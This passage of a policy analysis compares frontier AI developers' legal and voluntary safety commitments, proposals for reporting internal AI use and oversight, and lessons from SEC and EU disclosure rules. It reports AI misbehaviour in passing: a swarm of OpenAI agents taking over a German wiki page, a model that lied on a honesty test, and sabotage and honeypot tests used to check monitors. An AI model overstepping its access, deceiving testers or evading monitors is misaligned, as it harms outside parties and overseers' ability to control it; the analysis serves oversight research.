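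There is a reasonable case for having both a binding document and a voluntary one. A company may be willing to publish an ambitious goal only if missing it isn't an offence, so a single binding document might give readers only the cautious version. OpenAI's voluntary framework still includes its promise to halt development, which is some evidence for this, but Anthropic's dropped promise suggests that such goals may not last.

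Comparisons of the two companies should match legal documents with legal documents and voluntary policies with voluntary policies. The legal documents show what California can enforce, and the voluntary ones show what each company says it intends to do. Published scores can obscure this difference. SaferAI's 2025 comparison ranked Anthropic first, but it scored Anthropic's voluntary policy, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much the company has bound itself to do. If another developer puts its whole policy into one legal framework, a sentence there is a stronger commitment than the same sentence in Anthropic's or OpenAI's voluntary document.

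### Why modest promises are safer

Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will test its models four times a year, and another promises outside testing "where appropriate". If each arranges three tests in a year, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. A law that binds companies to what they write therefore penalises the more specific promise, and a reader who counted violations would think the first company was worse.

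Precise promises are also easier for outsiders to check, because vague ones let a company dispute what a word like "meaningful" means. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week after publishing that limit, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Google, by contrast, had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, Google first replied that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that it had run additional ones.

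Gallagher concludes that companies that write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. In line with that prediction, OpenAI and Anthropic both put weaker commitments in their legal documents than in their voluntary ones, and KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. But the law may not be the main cause. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" under a voluntary policy to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. The pressure came from the prospect of slowing down while competitors carried on, though he did not think it had led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

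The size of the fines supports this explanation. Gallagher argues that SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. If so, the fine alone also gives such a company little reason to write vaguely. Keeping a promise to halt development could cost far more than the fine for breaking it, though a public finding that the company had broken the law might also be expensive.

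Dean Ball, a policy analyst, says SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength because the technology changes so fast. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to leaving the job to the companies that must meet them.

SB 53 also doesn't force companies to protect themselves with vague wording, because it lets them change their frameworks as long as they publish the changes. OpenAI could have added "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the disputed safeguard before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston made a similar point when he told Nolan that the law basically requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice, describe it honestly and change it as needed. Companies can still weaken a promise just before it would constrain them, although readers can at least see the change.

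Specific wording can also help a company earn people's trust, and public criticism can change a company's behavior without a fine. OpenAI extended its monitoring and delayed its largest training run after July, although no court had ordered it to do either.

A duty that applied to every large developer would reduce the disadvantage a company faces when it alone makes a demanding promise. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before, by adding requirements for monitoring and security during development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. That objection is weaker while the duties apply only to large frontier developers,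 and Kimura accepted that the protections might be needed anyway.

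## How can internal use of AI be reported in comparable terms?

Whether one of OpenAI's promises covered its July test depended partly on whether a test counts as internal deployment. Every report on internal use raises similar questions. The state laws largely let companies decide what to include in their summaries of internal use, and several groups have proposed ways to fill that gap. Answers to most of their questions would give officials useful information about one company, but fewer would let officials compare two companies, because developers could count different models, pieces of work or units.

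### Which models count

Kwon and Casper, like some earlier researchers, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that definition because it leaves out models that a company also sells. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's own research, development or infrastructure. These tasks include machine learning engineering, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that the company uses to build and run its models. They call a model that only its developer can use an "unreleased model", and say it has some risks of its own.

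*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives a third definition of internal use, which covers unreleased models as well as released models that staff use with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Reporting covers a system if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released to the public.

| Model and use | Exclusive to the company? | Used for privileged tasks? | Riskier than the developer's public models? |
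|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, more capable model that writes training code | Included | Included | Included |
| Model on sale, in the version customers get, that writes training code | Left out | Included | Left out |
| Version of a model on sale with its safety filters removed, for testing biological risks | Included, if the version counts as a separate system | Included | Included |
| Unreleased, more capable model that only drafts marketing copy | Included | Left out | Included |
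| Unreleased, more capable model that writes training code and that a few outside partners also use | Left out | Included | Included |

According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, releasing it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Read literally, the exclusive definition stopped covering the model once the partners had access, even if Anthropic's staff went on using it exactly as before.

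The most important case is probably a model that is on sale but also writes training code. A developer that did most of its research with such a model would have nothing to report under the exclusive definition. The privileged-task definition also fits the state laws better, since they refer to the internal use of a developer's "frontier models" without requiring that the models be unreleased. However, it misses an unreleased model that nobody uses for privileged work, even though someone might want to steal it. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies are very likely to use such models for privileged tasks.

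The relative-risk test can also treat identical internal models differently. Suppose two developers use the same model internally, but only one has already released a model that is just as risky. Only the other, more cautious developer's internal model would be in scope. Delaney and colleagues partly correct for this by advising at least a brief report on any model above the statutory computing threshold. Their test is also narrower than their definition, which includes released models with expanded access. The test lists only greater capability, weaker safeguards and novel training methods, so a company could give a model it already sells permission to change its training code and argue that the model was out of scope.

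A regulator could adopt the privileged-task definition and require companies to mark which of the models it covers are unreleased. Readers could then separate released models from unreleased ones, which they can't do if a company reports only on unreleased models.

### What the reports would contain

Charnock and colleagues suggest 15 questions in four categories:

- Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on public tests of AI research ability, what proportion of internal inference (the running of trained models) goes to them, and where their abilities differ from those of public models.
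- Usage: what tasks they do, whether they usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: what safeguards are in place, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them.
- Governance: which uses the company prohibits, what rules and reporting channels employees have, which behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how often it reviews its practices, and who has access.

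Five of the 15 questions call for numbers: the two sets of test scores, the share of inference, the share of changes reviewed, and the approximate number of employees with access. The question about steering calls for a rough range, and the rest call for prose. Charnock and colleagues think four of the questions offer significant benefits with little burden on companies. Three of these, on the behaviours a company watches for, the differences from public models, and the safeguards, call for prose. The fourth calls for a number, the share of pipeline changes that experts review.

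Delaney and colleagues designed their guide so that one report could satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. The company would make a safety case against two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an insider who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each threat, it would discuss means, motive and opportunity. Evidence about a model's means includes its test scores and its ability to hide its reasoning. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model a seemingly unmonitored chance to act against its developer. For opportunity, the company would describe the model's permissions, how much of its code goes into production without human review, and what fraction of known bad actions the monitoring system catches.

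This structure would help a regulator even without common measures. If one developer argued that its model was unable to sabotage research and another argued that its model was able but not inclined to, the regulator would know to request different evidence from each. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments based on inability will weaken as models improve, so the regulator would also know that the first argument was likely to fail sooner. They don't require every item in every report, but companies would have to explain what they left out. Readers could then tell a deliberate omission from an oversight, but they still wouldn't have the missing figure.

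In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI R&D has been automated and how that affects oversight. They want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Some measures come from experiments, such as instructing a model to sabotage a project and recording how often the company's systems catch it. Others come from staff surveys, operational records such as defects in AI-generated work, or organisational data such as headcount. Most would produce numbers, though one is a list of what AI systems are allowed to do without human approval.

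Chan and colleagues warn that comparing companies could mislead without standard protocols, because each might define a task, a defect or a review differently. The capital share is one of their more promising measures for comparison:

capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

Companies already track both amounts, and standard tax definitions of research and development could help make them comparable across companies. But the share rises when computing gets more expensive or a company trains a larger model, as well as when AI replaces human work.

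The most prescriptive proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Developers would file confidential reports every quarter, the same schedule on which listed companies report to the US securities regulator. They would report auditable measures in four categories set by statute, including the share of computing devoted to autonomous work in each. Companies' own estimates, such as how many researchers' hours the AI replaced, could only supplement these measures. Companies would also report what share of autonomous outputs a human examined and assess their human review against a predefined test. One condition of the test is that the volume and speed of the outputs still allow a supervisor to assess each one substantively, so even this proposal leaves some room for judgement.

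The table shows how two companies with the same practices could still give different answers.

| Item | Form | How the answers could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline changes that an expert reviewed | Number | One company counts all changes, the other only major ones |
| Inference that goes to internal models | Number | One counts tokens, the other computing |
| Time that models run without steering | Range | One counts clicking "continue" as steering |
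| Bad actions that the monitor catches | Number | One tests the monitor with crude sabotage, the other with subtle sabotage |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Number | One counts only defects that reach production |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Number and prose | One records a misread instruction as an attempt, the other as a mistake |
| Computing devoted to autonomous work | Number | One calls work autonomous only if no human approves any step |
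| Safeguards | Prose | One describes each filter, the other a "monitoring system" |

All the schemes for regular reports also contain new trigger terms. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner after a "significant change" in internal use, and concede that somebody still has to define that term more concretely. Delaney and colleagues call for an update within 14 days if a change invalidates the safety case. ARI gives developers four business days to report a "material" change in automation after they discover it.

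### Two invented examples

Suppose developers A and B each make 10,000 changes to their training pipelines in a quarter. Both are asked what proportion of those changes a human expert reviewed.

| Invented figures | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Changes that an expert reviewed | 4,000 (40%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| "Major" changes that an expert reviewed | Not counted separately | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
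| Figure in the report | 40% | 90% |

B seems more than twice as thorough, but it reviewed fewer changes than A. Outside its "major" category, it reviewed only 2,100 of 9,000 changes, or 23%. B could still be the more careful company. A's 4,000 reviews might include all of its riskiest changes or none of them, and a company with limited staff should probably concentrate on the risky ones. Officials would need both counts from both companies, with "major" defined in advance, for example as any change to training data, the scoring of a model's answers or the monitoring system. They'd also need a rule for counting changes, because one team may submit ten small edits separately and another may combine them.

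The word "reviewed" can be as ambiguous as the word "major". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of automation inside the company, says that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. A company with such a tool could report that it reviews 100% of changes even if no human reads them. Charnock and colleagues prevent this by specifying review by a human expert and asking for the method.

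A person can approve code without understanding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that outside auditors pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If staff failed to understand 10% of the work, 22 audits would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). The share of audits passed might be a better measure than the share of changes reviewed, but no frontier developer has tried the method, and two auditors might grade the same answers differently.

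The other example shows that a model's share of internal use depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose an internal model handles 10% of the tokens a company processes for its own use, and uses nine times as much computing per token as the company's other models. For every 100 tokens, the internal model uses 10 × 9 = 90 units of computing, and the other models use 90 × 1 = 90. The internal model's share is 10% by tokens and 50% by computing. In general, a model with a share s of the tokens and k times the computing per token accounts for sk ÷ (sk + 1 − s) of the computing.

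Charnock and colleagues would let companies answer this question in computing operations, hours of chip time or tokens. If the internal model ran on chips twice as fast as the rest, its share of chip hours would be 45 ÷ (45 + 90), or 33%. A company could truthfully report 10% (tokens), 33% (chip hours) or 50% (operations), and could make its use of the model seem to fall by changing units between reports. Computing operations are the best single unit for tracking how much of its resources a company commits to a model. Requiring tokens as well would take little extra work.

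### What developers disclosed in 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures about their internal use in 2026. The figures contain real cases of the same problems.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That share covers production code. Anthropic's leadership puts it above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included, according to The Decoder. In an account of how agents are changing work, OpenAI reported that its coding agent Codex produced more than 85% of the average worker's output tokens, but 99.8% of all output tokens at the company. These figures differ because the average gives every employee equal weight, while the total mostly reflects the heaviest users.

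Measures of speed vary even more. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Yet in its August risk report, the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The figures differ because they measure different things, namely lines of code, people's impressions of their own output, and overall progress. A company free to choose its measure could therefore truthfully report a factor of eight, four or less than two.

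Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and said the questions were poorly framed and not fine-grained enough. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

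OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how long agents run. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails appears to count as much as one that succeeds. "Researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so a rival that counted only scientists would probably get a different ratio. The median researcher also used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so that figure could fall simply because OpenAI cut its prices.

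The two companies' success rates aren't comparable because they treat human help differently. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May, counting a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. OpenAI counts some tasks as successes even when a person intervened, including more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. A session that an employee corrected halfway through could therefore be a success at OpenAI and a failure at Anthropic. At both companies, an AI system judged which work succeeded.

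Epoch AI, a research organisation, provides the closest thing to a common standard. Anthropic used Epoch's automation scale to rate its own work. Bodkin and colleagues report that 26% of the company's research and development in August was at the level where Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work. OpenAI instead used Epoch's list of research activities to sort its agents' tokens into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning accounted for very few of the tokens. If each company published the automation level for each phase, readers could begin to compare the companies, though each would still be rating its own work.

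OpenAI did not report how many times its models tried to subvert research, which is one of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose. In the week OpenAI published its figures, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that the company had failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Even an honest count might have left out the takeover, because the target was not OpenAI's own research.

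Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has proposed a level at which any of these figures would trigger limits. The figures can show a trend within each company, but not which company has automated more of its research.

### Could companies report what they spend on safety research?

Readers might want to know whether a developer's safety work is keeping pace with its work on more capable models. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing the two by giving models separate tests for each kind of research, asking safety and pre-training teams how much AI speeds them up, and breaking down headcount by team. Each of these comparisons depends on what the company counts as safety research.

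Even a developer reporting in good faith can struggle to separate safety work from capabilities work. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open safety problem, how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked for 800 hours, used about $18,000 of computing, and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. Anthropic also presents the result as evidence that Claude can run a research project and is getting closer to building its own successors, so the $18,000 could reasonably be reported as spending on either safety or capabilities.

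OpenAI has classified computing by purpose. After the July breach, it wrote that most of the computing for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August went to runs "intended to test" safety and security improvements. Those runs were also experiments on its most capable models, so another developer might have recorded them as ordinary model development, or split them between safety work and model development.

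The label would matter more if money or permission depended on it. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal to cap the computing that companies may use for capabilities research. Under that cap, every run that a company reclassified as safety work would free computing for something else. OpenAI's data show that in the week after the company put new security restrictions on Astra in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. This was open substitution, not relabelling, but it suggests that a cap on one category would push companies to reclassify work to avoid it.

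Classifying AI use by team would be easier to audit, because a company knows who works where. But it would miss engineers on other teams who build safeguards, and would count everything a safety team did, including work that mainly improved the product. A company could also change its reported figures by renaming a team.

A single total for "safety research" is therefore unlikely to be comparable across companies. A regulator could get more comparable figures by listing narrower activities, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring internal agents and trying to defeat the company's own safeguards, and requiring companies to report the computing and staff time spent on each. ARI's blueprint would need rules of this kind because one of its four categories is "safety, evaluation, and oversight", and the blueprint leaves the subcategories to the regulator.

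Companies could separately report work that serves both purposes, which would turn the safety total into a range. If 5% of a company's research spending clearly went to safety and another 15% was mixed, its range would be 5% to 20%. If a rival's range were 10% to 12%, readers would see that they could not tell which company spent a larger share on safety.

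## What have other disclosure rules shown about discretion and comparability?

Developers that choose their own units and categories might still settle on common ones if investors and customers press them for comparable figures. Regulators outside AI have tried both letting companies choose what to report and prescribing it. Researchers have measured the results of a 2020 US rule on workforce disclosure, which left the content almost entirely open, and of 2025 European templates for reporting on social media moderation, which fixed the items and the format.

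### A workforce rule without definitions

In August 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, added "human capital" to the subjects that companies must cover in their annual reports. They must describe their workforce where this is material to understanding the business, and include any measures they focus on in managing it. Many investors had asked for standard figures on pay, diversity and staff turnover, according to *Human Capital Disclosures* (Bourveau, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023).

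The SEC refused to set fixed requirements. It did not believe they would make the reports more comparable, because companies define and calculate workforce measures in different ways. It also declined to define "human capital", since the meaning could differ between industries and change over time. SB 53 works in much the same way when it requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" a topic.

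In *Human Capital Disclosure*, Batish and colleagues (2021) studied the first 100 reports from companies worth at least $1 billion. They judged most of the disclosures to be boilerplate without figures, which made annual reports longer but not more informative. According to a summary by the CHRO Association, a human resources group, the typical disclosure grew from 84 words before the rule to 782 after it. A fifth of the companies made no material change.

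*Corporate Human Capital Disclosures* (Demers, Wang and Wu, 2022) used software to analyse the first filings of 3,668 companies. Numbers made up only 2.6% of the median company's text, and 16% of companies wrote fewer than 100 words. On average, companies used nearly four times as many positive words as negative ones, while the rest of their business descriptions were slightly negative in tone. Companies with more institutional investors wrote longer and more positive passages, but not more specific ones, so pressure from these investors seems to have had little effect on substance.

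Companies that filed later in the first year could read earlier filings. Their passages were longer, more positive and more alike, but no more specific. Such copying makes reports look similar without making them comparable, because two companies that use the same phrase about valuing employees may treat their employees very differently.

Bourveau and colleagues collected by hand every workforce figure in the 12,356 annual reports that 2,395 companies filed between 2018 and 2023. They also checked which companies reported the figures that SASB, a private standard-setter, recommends for their industry.

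| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a "human capital" heading | Under 1% | Over 85% |
| Companies giving at least one workforce figure | 40% | 72% |
| Average number of figures, among companies that gave any | About 1 | About 2.5 |
| Companies giving at least one figure recommended for their industry | 9% | 25% |

The rule probably increased disclosure, although most of the new figures concerned diversity and staff turnover, and the Black Lives Matter protests and the pandemic had made investors more interested in both. But companies did not converge on the same figures. Bourveau and colleagues measured convergence by taking each figure's share of all the figures that an industry reported, squaring the shares and adding them. If four companies each report the same single figure, this index is 1. If each reports a different one, it is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. The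 index fell sharply when the rule took effect, because companies introduced so many new figures, and then stayed flat for three years. For 98% of the recommended figures, more than a quarter of the companies in the relevant industry still reported nothing.

Companies also left out figures that would have embarrassed them. The researchers could check this by comparing the annual reports with the federal workplace safety agency's own records of incidents. Companies with poor safety records were less likely to publish safety figures, but no less likely to publish other workforce figures. Because they could omit a category, they had no need to manipulate it. In interviews at 16 companies, almost everyone said companies typically report figures that suit their corporate story. Most of the companies also saw publishing a figure as an implicit commitment to keep publishing it, which could hurt them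 if the figure got worse.

Companies' freedom to choose what they disclose has also made it harder to compare one company's reports over time. *Five Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures* (2026), a survey of 100 of the largest listed companies by the law firm Gibson Dunn, found that 85% shortened their disclosures in 2025 and 72% covered fewer topics. The main reason was the changed legal and political climate around diversity programmes. The abbreviation "DEI", for diversity, equity and inclusion, disappeared from all 100 reports.

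None of this proves that a list of required figures would have worked better. Bourveau and colleagues think comparability might require one, but say their results do not show whether it would be worth the cost. The SEC had planned a more prescriptive workforce rule but removed it from its agenda in 2025. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has since begun a review of the wider rulebook, Regulation S-K, to avoid compelling companies to disclose immaterial information (Atkins, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). The SEC's detailed 2024 climate rules might have provided a useful contrast, but they never took effect, and the agency now proposes to rescind them (Cooley, *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026).

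### One template, several meanings

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how they moderate content. Those with at least 45 million users in the EU report twice a year. Platforms must also file a record of each decision, with the reasons for it, in a public database. Researchers can therefore check a platform's reported totals against these records, but outsiders have no comparable way to check an AI developer's report.

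Early reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) were hard to compare because platforms used different formats and different categories of content. The largest platforms also reported on different periods, depending on when the European Commission had designated each one as very large. From 1 July 2025 the Commission fixed the periods, the content and a machine-readable format. Platforms published their first reports in this form in February 2026, and the Commission welcomed them in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

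In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first reports from eight large social media platforms with 630 million database records from the same six months. The templates were an improvement because researchers could now check the reports systematically by computer, but the platforms had often put different things under the same heading.

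Each platform had to report three measures of how well its automated moderation worked. Accuracy is the share of its decisions that were right. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
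| YouTube: users' posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube: advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

A reader who ranked the platforms by accuracy would put YouTube's moderation of users' posts above TikTok's, even though YouTube reported catching almost nothing. YouTube's accuracy and recall figures could both be correct. Suppose a system checks a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules, and it catches 15 of those and wrongly flags two others. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts it catches, is 0.15%. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, is 15 out of 17, or 88%. Its accuracy is 99% because it correctly leaves nearly all the harmless posts alone. The platforms may also have measured recall on different sets of posts, such as all posts or only those that users had reported, in which case even the recall figures would not be comparable.

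The platforms' reports often disagreed with their own database records. The table gives both counts of how often each platform acted on its own initiative against content that broke its terms of service. The two counts should in principle match.

| | Public database | Platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
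| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube: users' posts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

Snapchat had the opposite mismatch for actions that followed a notice of illegal content, with about 1.8 million in the database and 2,961 in its report. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or systems within a company produce the two sets of data, using different interpretations of the same duties. X received the lowest possible score for its database records and tied for the highest score for its report.

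Platforms were especially inconsistent in how they used the word "automated". Pinterest attributed a very high share of its decisions to automation alone in its report, but described 99% of them as only partly automated in its database records. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated.

Trujillo and colleagues were not looking for deliberate gaming, and the discrepancies run in both directions, so confusion explains many of them at least as well as gaming does. Some categories would still be easy to exploit. LinkedIn and Pinterest record content that breaks both the law and their own terms as a breach of terms, and a platform that does this can report very little illegal content even if it removes a lot of it.

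Fixed items also caused problems. The template requires results for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Snapchat does not generally track the language of a post, so it reported by country instead. Trujillo and colleagues recommend allowing controlled departures from the template in such cases, along with working definitions of terms like "automated" and a computer check of every report before publication. That check could have caught YouTube's entry for its number of users, which was a link to a PDF instead of the figures. It might also have flagged a figure of 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

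### What companies mean by "artificial intelligence"

The SEC has no separate disclosure item for AI, so listed companies decide whether AI is important enough to mention and what the term covers. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of these mentions were generic or gave no details of how the company was reducing the risk, much like the early workforce disclosures.

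In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend guidance on AI disclosure, according to its *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. Under the proposal, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), each company would define AI, either in its own words or by adopting an existing definition, such as the one in a 2020 federal law. It would also disclose how its board oversees AI, if it does, and report separately the material effects of AI on its internal operations and on its products.

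A stated definition would help readers avoid false comparisons, but would not always give them enough information to make valid ones. Suppose two banks each use 400 statistical models to score loans and detect fraud, and 12 tools that generate text. One bank defines AI as any system that learns from data, and reports 412 systems. The other counts only generative AI, and reports 12. Without the definitions, the first bank would appear to use about 34 times as much AI. With the definitions, a reader would know that the figures count different things, but could not work out what either bank would have reported under the other's definition. If the first bank also had to report how many of its 412 systems were generative, the reader could see that both banks use 12 generative systems.

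Companies could also change their definitions. If the first bank adopted the narrower definition a year later, its reported use of AI would fall by 97% even if it hadn't switched off any systems. A rule could prevent this by requiring the bank to recalculate the previous year's figure using the new definition, much as companies do when they change an accounting policy.

Under the proposal, a company would have to choose one definition of AI and use it throughout its filing. This would make it harder to define AI broadly when describing growth and narrowly when describing risks, as companies have reason to do. The committee found that companies both overstate and underreport their use of AI, partly because they are unsure what is material. The SEC has begun to pursue companies that exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing".

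In *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2025) asked the committee why the SEC should force conformity when a small company uses AI differently from a global one, and why it should define an emerging technology instead of leaving that to the companies using it. These are better arguments against an official definition than against the committee's proposal, which would let companies write their own. Peirce also warned that requiring companies to disclose board oversight could lead them to set up oversight they don't need. That is a serious objection to a rule meant only to inform investors, but a weaker one to AI safety laws, which are partly meant to change what companies do.

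Atkins told the same meeting that existing rules already require companies to report on AI where it is material (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025). In a later speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, he argued that "checklists" cannot replace disclosure based on what matters to shareholders, and that adding items for every new technology would destroy the system's discipline. The two committee members who voted against the proposal objected to the extra procedure and thought the proposal conflicted with the SEC's aim of reducing disclosure (Shibolet, *SEC IAC Approves AI Disclosure Recommendations*). Crowell & Moring expected the SEC not to act on the recommendation, so the case for having companies state their own definitions still rests on argument rather than measured results.

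### What a share offering adds

A developer that sells shares to the public takes on these duties to investors. Anthropic began the process of going public on 1 June 2026, when it confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC and announced the submission. A registration statement can reveal new facts about a developer, and securities law gives the developer strong reasons not to mislead readers. But the SEC's rules do not include a common measure of AI safety for developers to report.

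They also leave out much that matters to the public. In September 2026 an explainer from CNA, a Singaporean news broadcaster, noted that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors. Developers have no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour, such as deceiving testers, that has not yet caused concrete harm.

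Materiality makes disclosures harder to compare because it depends on a company's size and business. Suppose two developers' models each escape from a test, and each escape costs $200 million to put right. A company that makes $1 billion a year in profit would probably have to tell investors, because the cost is a fifth of its profit. For a group that makes $100 billion, mostly from advertising, the cost is 0.2% of profit, and the group might reasonably say nothing. An investor could defend both decisions, but someone comparing the safety of the two models would see an incident at only one developer. Anthropic's filing is therefore a poor basis for comparing its safety with that of Google or Meta, whose models belong to much larger businesses.

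### How far the lessons carry to frontier AI

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the stock market. A regulator or researcher can read every large developer's report and ask each company what it meant, which nobody could do for 2,395 companies. Developers can also watch one another, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun borrowing from Epoch AI's categories for research automation. They might converge faster than companies did under the workforce rule. But the European evidence comes from only eight platforms, and they still disagreed about what "automated" meant, even with a detailed template and a regulator able to fine them.

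Selective reporting is also harder to detect when there are few companies. Bourveau and colleagues had thousands of filings and an independent record of accidents, so they could show that companies with poor safety records withheld safety figures. If one of five developers omits a test result, readers cannot use statistics to tell whether the result was bad, the test was unsuitable or the company never ran it.

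The measures for frontier AI are also less settled. Recall has a textbook formula, yet readers of the platforms' reports still could not be sure that the figures were comparable. Developers have no formula for how much a model helps someone build a weapon, so a template that named the result to report, but not how to measure it, would probably produce even less comparable answers. The strongest objection to prescription in AI is that a badly chosen test could draw effort away from better safety work. Neither the workforce rule nor the moderation templates tested that objection, because both concerned how companies describe work they were already doing.

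Workplace injuries and removed posts are common enough to leave a record against which researchers can check a company's claims, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose five developers each had an independent 6% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that none of them would cause one in ten years is 0.94^50, or about 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only modest evidence that the yearly risk was below 6%, itself an alarmingly high level, and would not show which developer was safest. More frequent events, such as failed safeguards and near misses, would give researchers more data, but most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve actual harm.

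The mismatches at YouTube and Snapchat were discovered because European law makes two records of the same decisions public. The American AI laws don't provide two records of the same activities, since transparency reports and internal-use summaries cover different ones. A log of every test behind a reported result, even if shared with an official in confidence, would let the official check whether the developer had left out the runs that went badly.

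Fixed topics would partly protect readers from the kind of retreat Gibson Dunn recorded in 2025. A large developer cannot omit the security of model weights from its framework, because the state laws require the topic. But it can stop publishing any figure it volunteered, and the workforce filings suggest many companies may do so at once when a subject becomes politically awkward.

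## How much can be made public?

Publishing a complete log of a developer's tests could show attackers which safeguards failed and rivals how the developer builds its models. Disclosure laws therefore let companies withhold some details to protect security or trade secrets. The US Constitution also limits what a law can make companies disclose, because requiring a company to publish something regulates its speech.

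### What companies may remove

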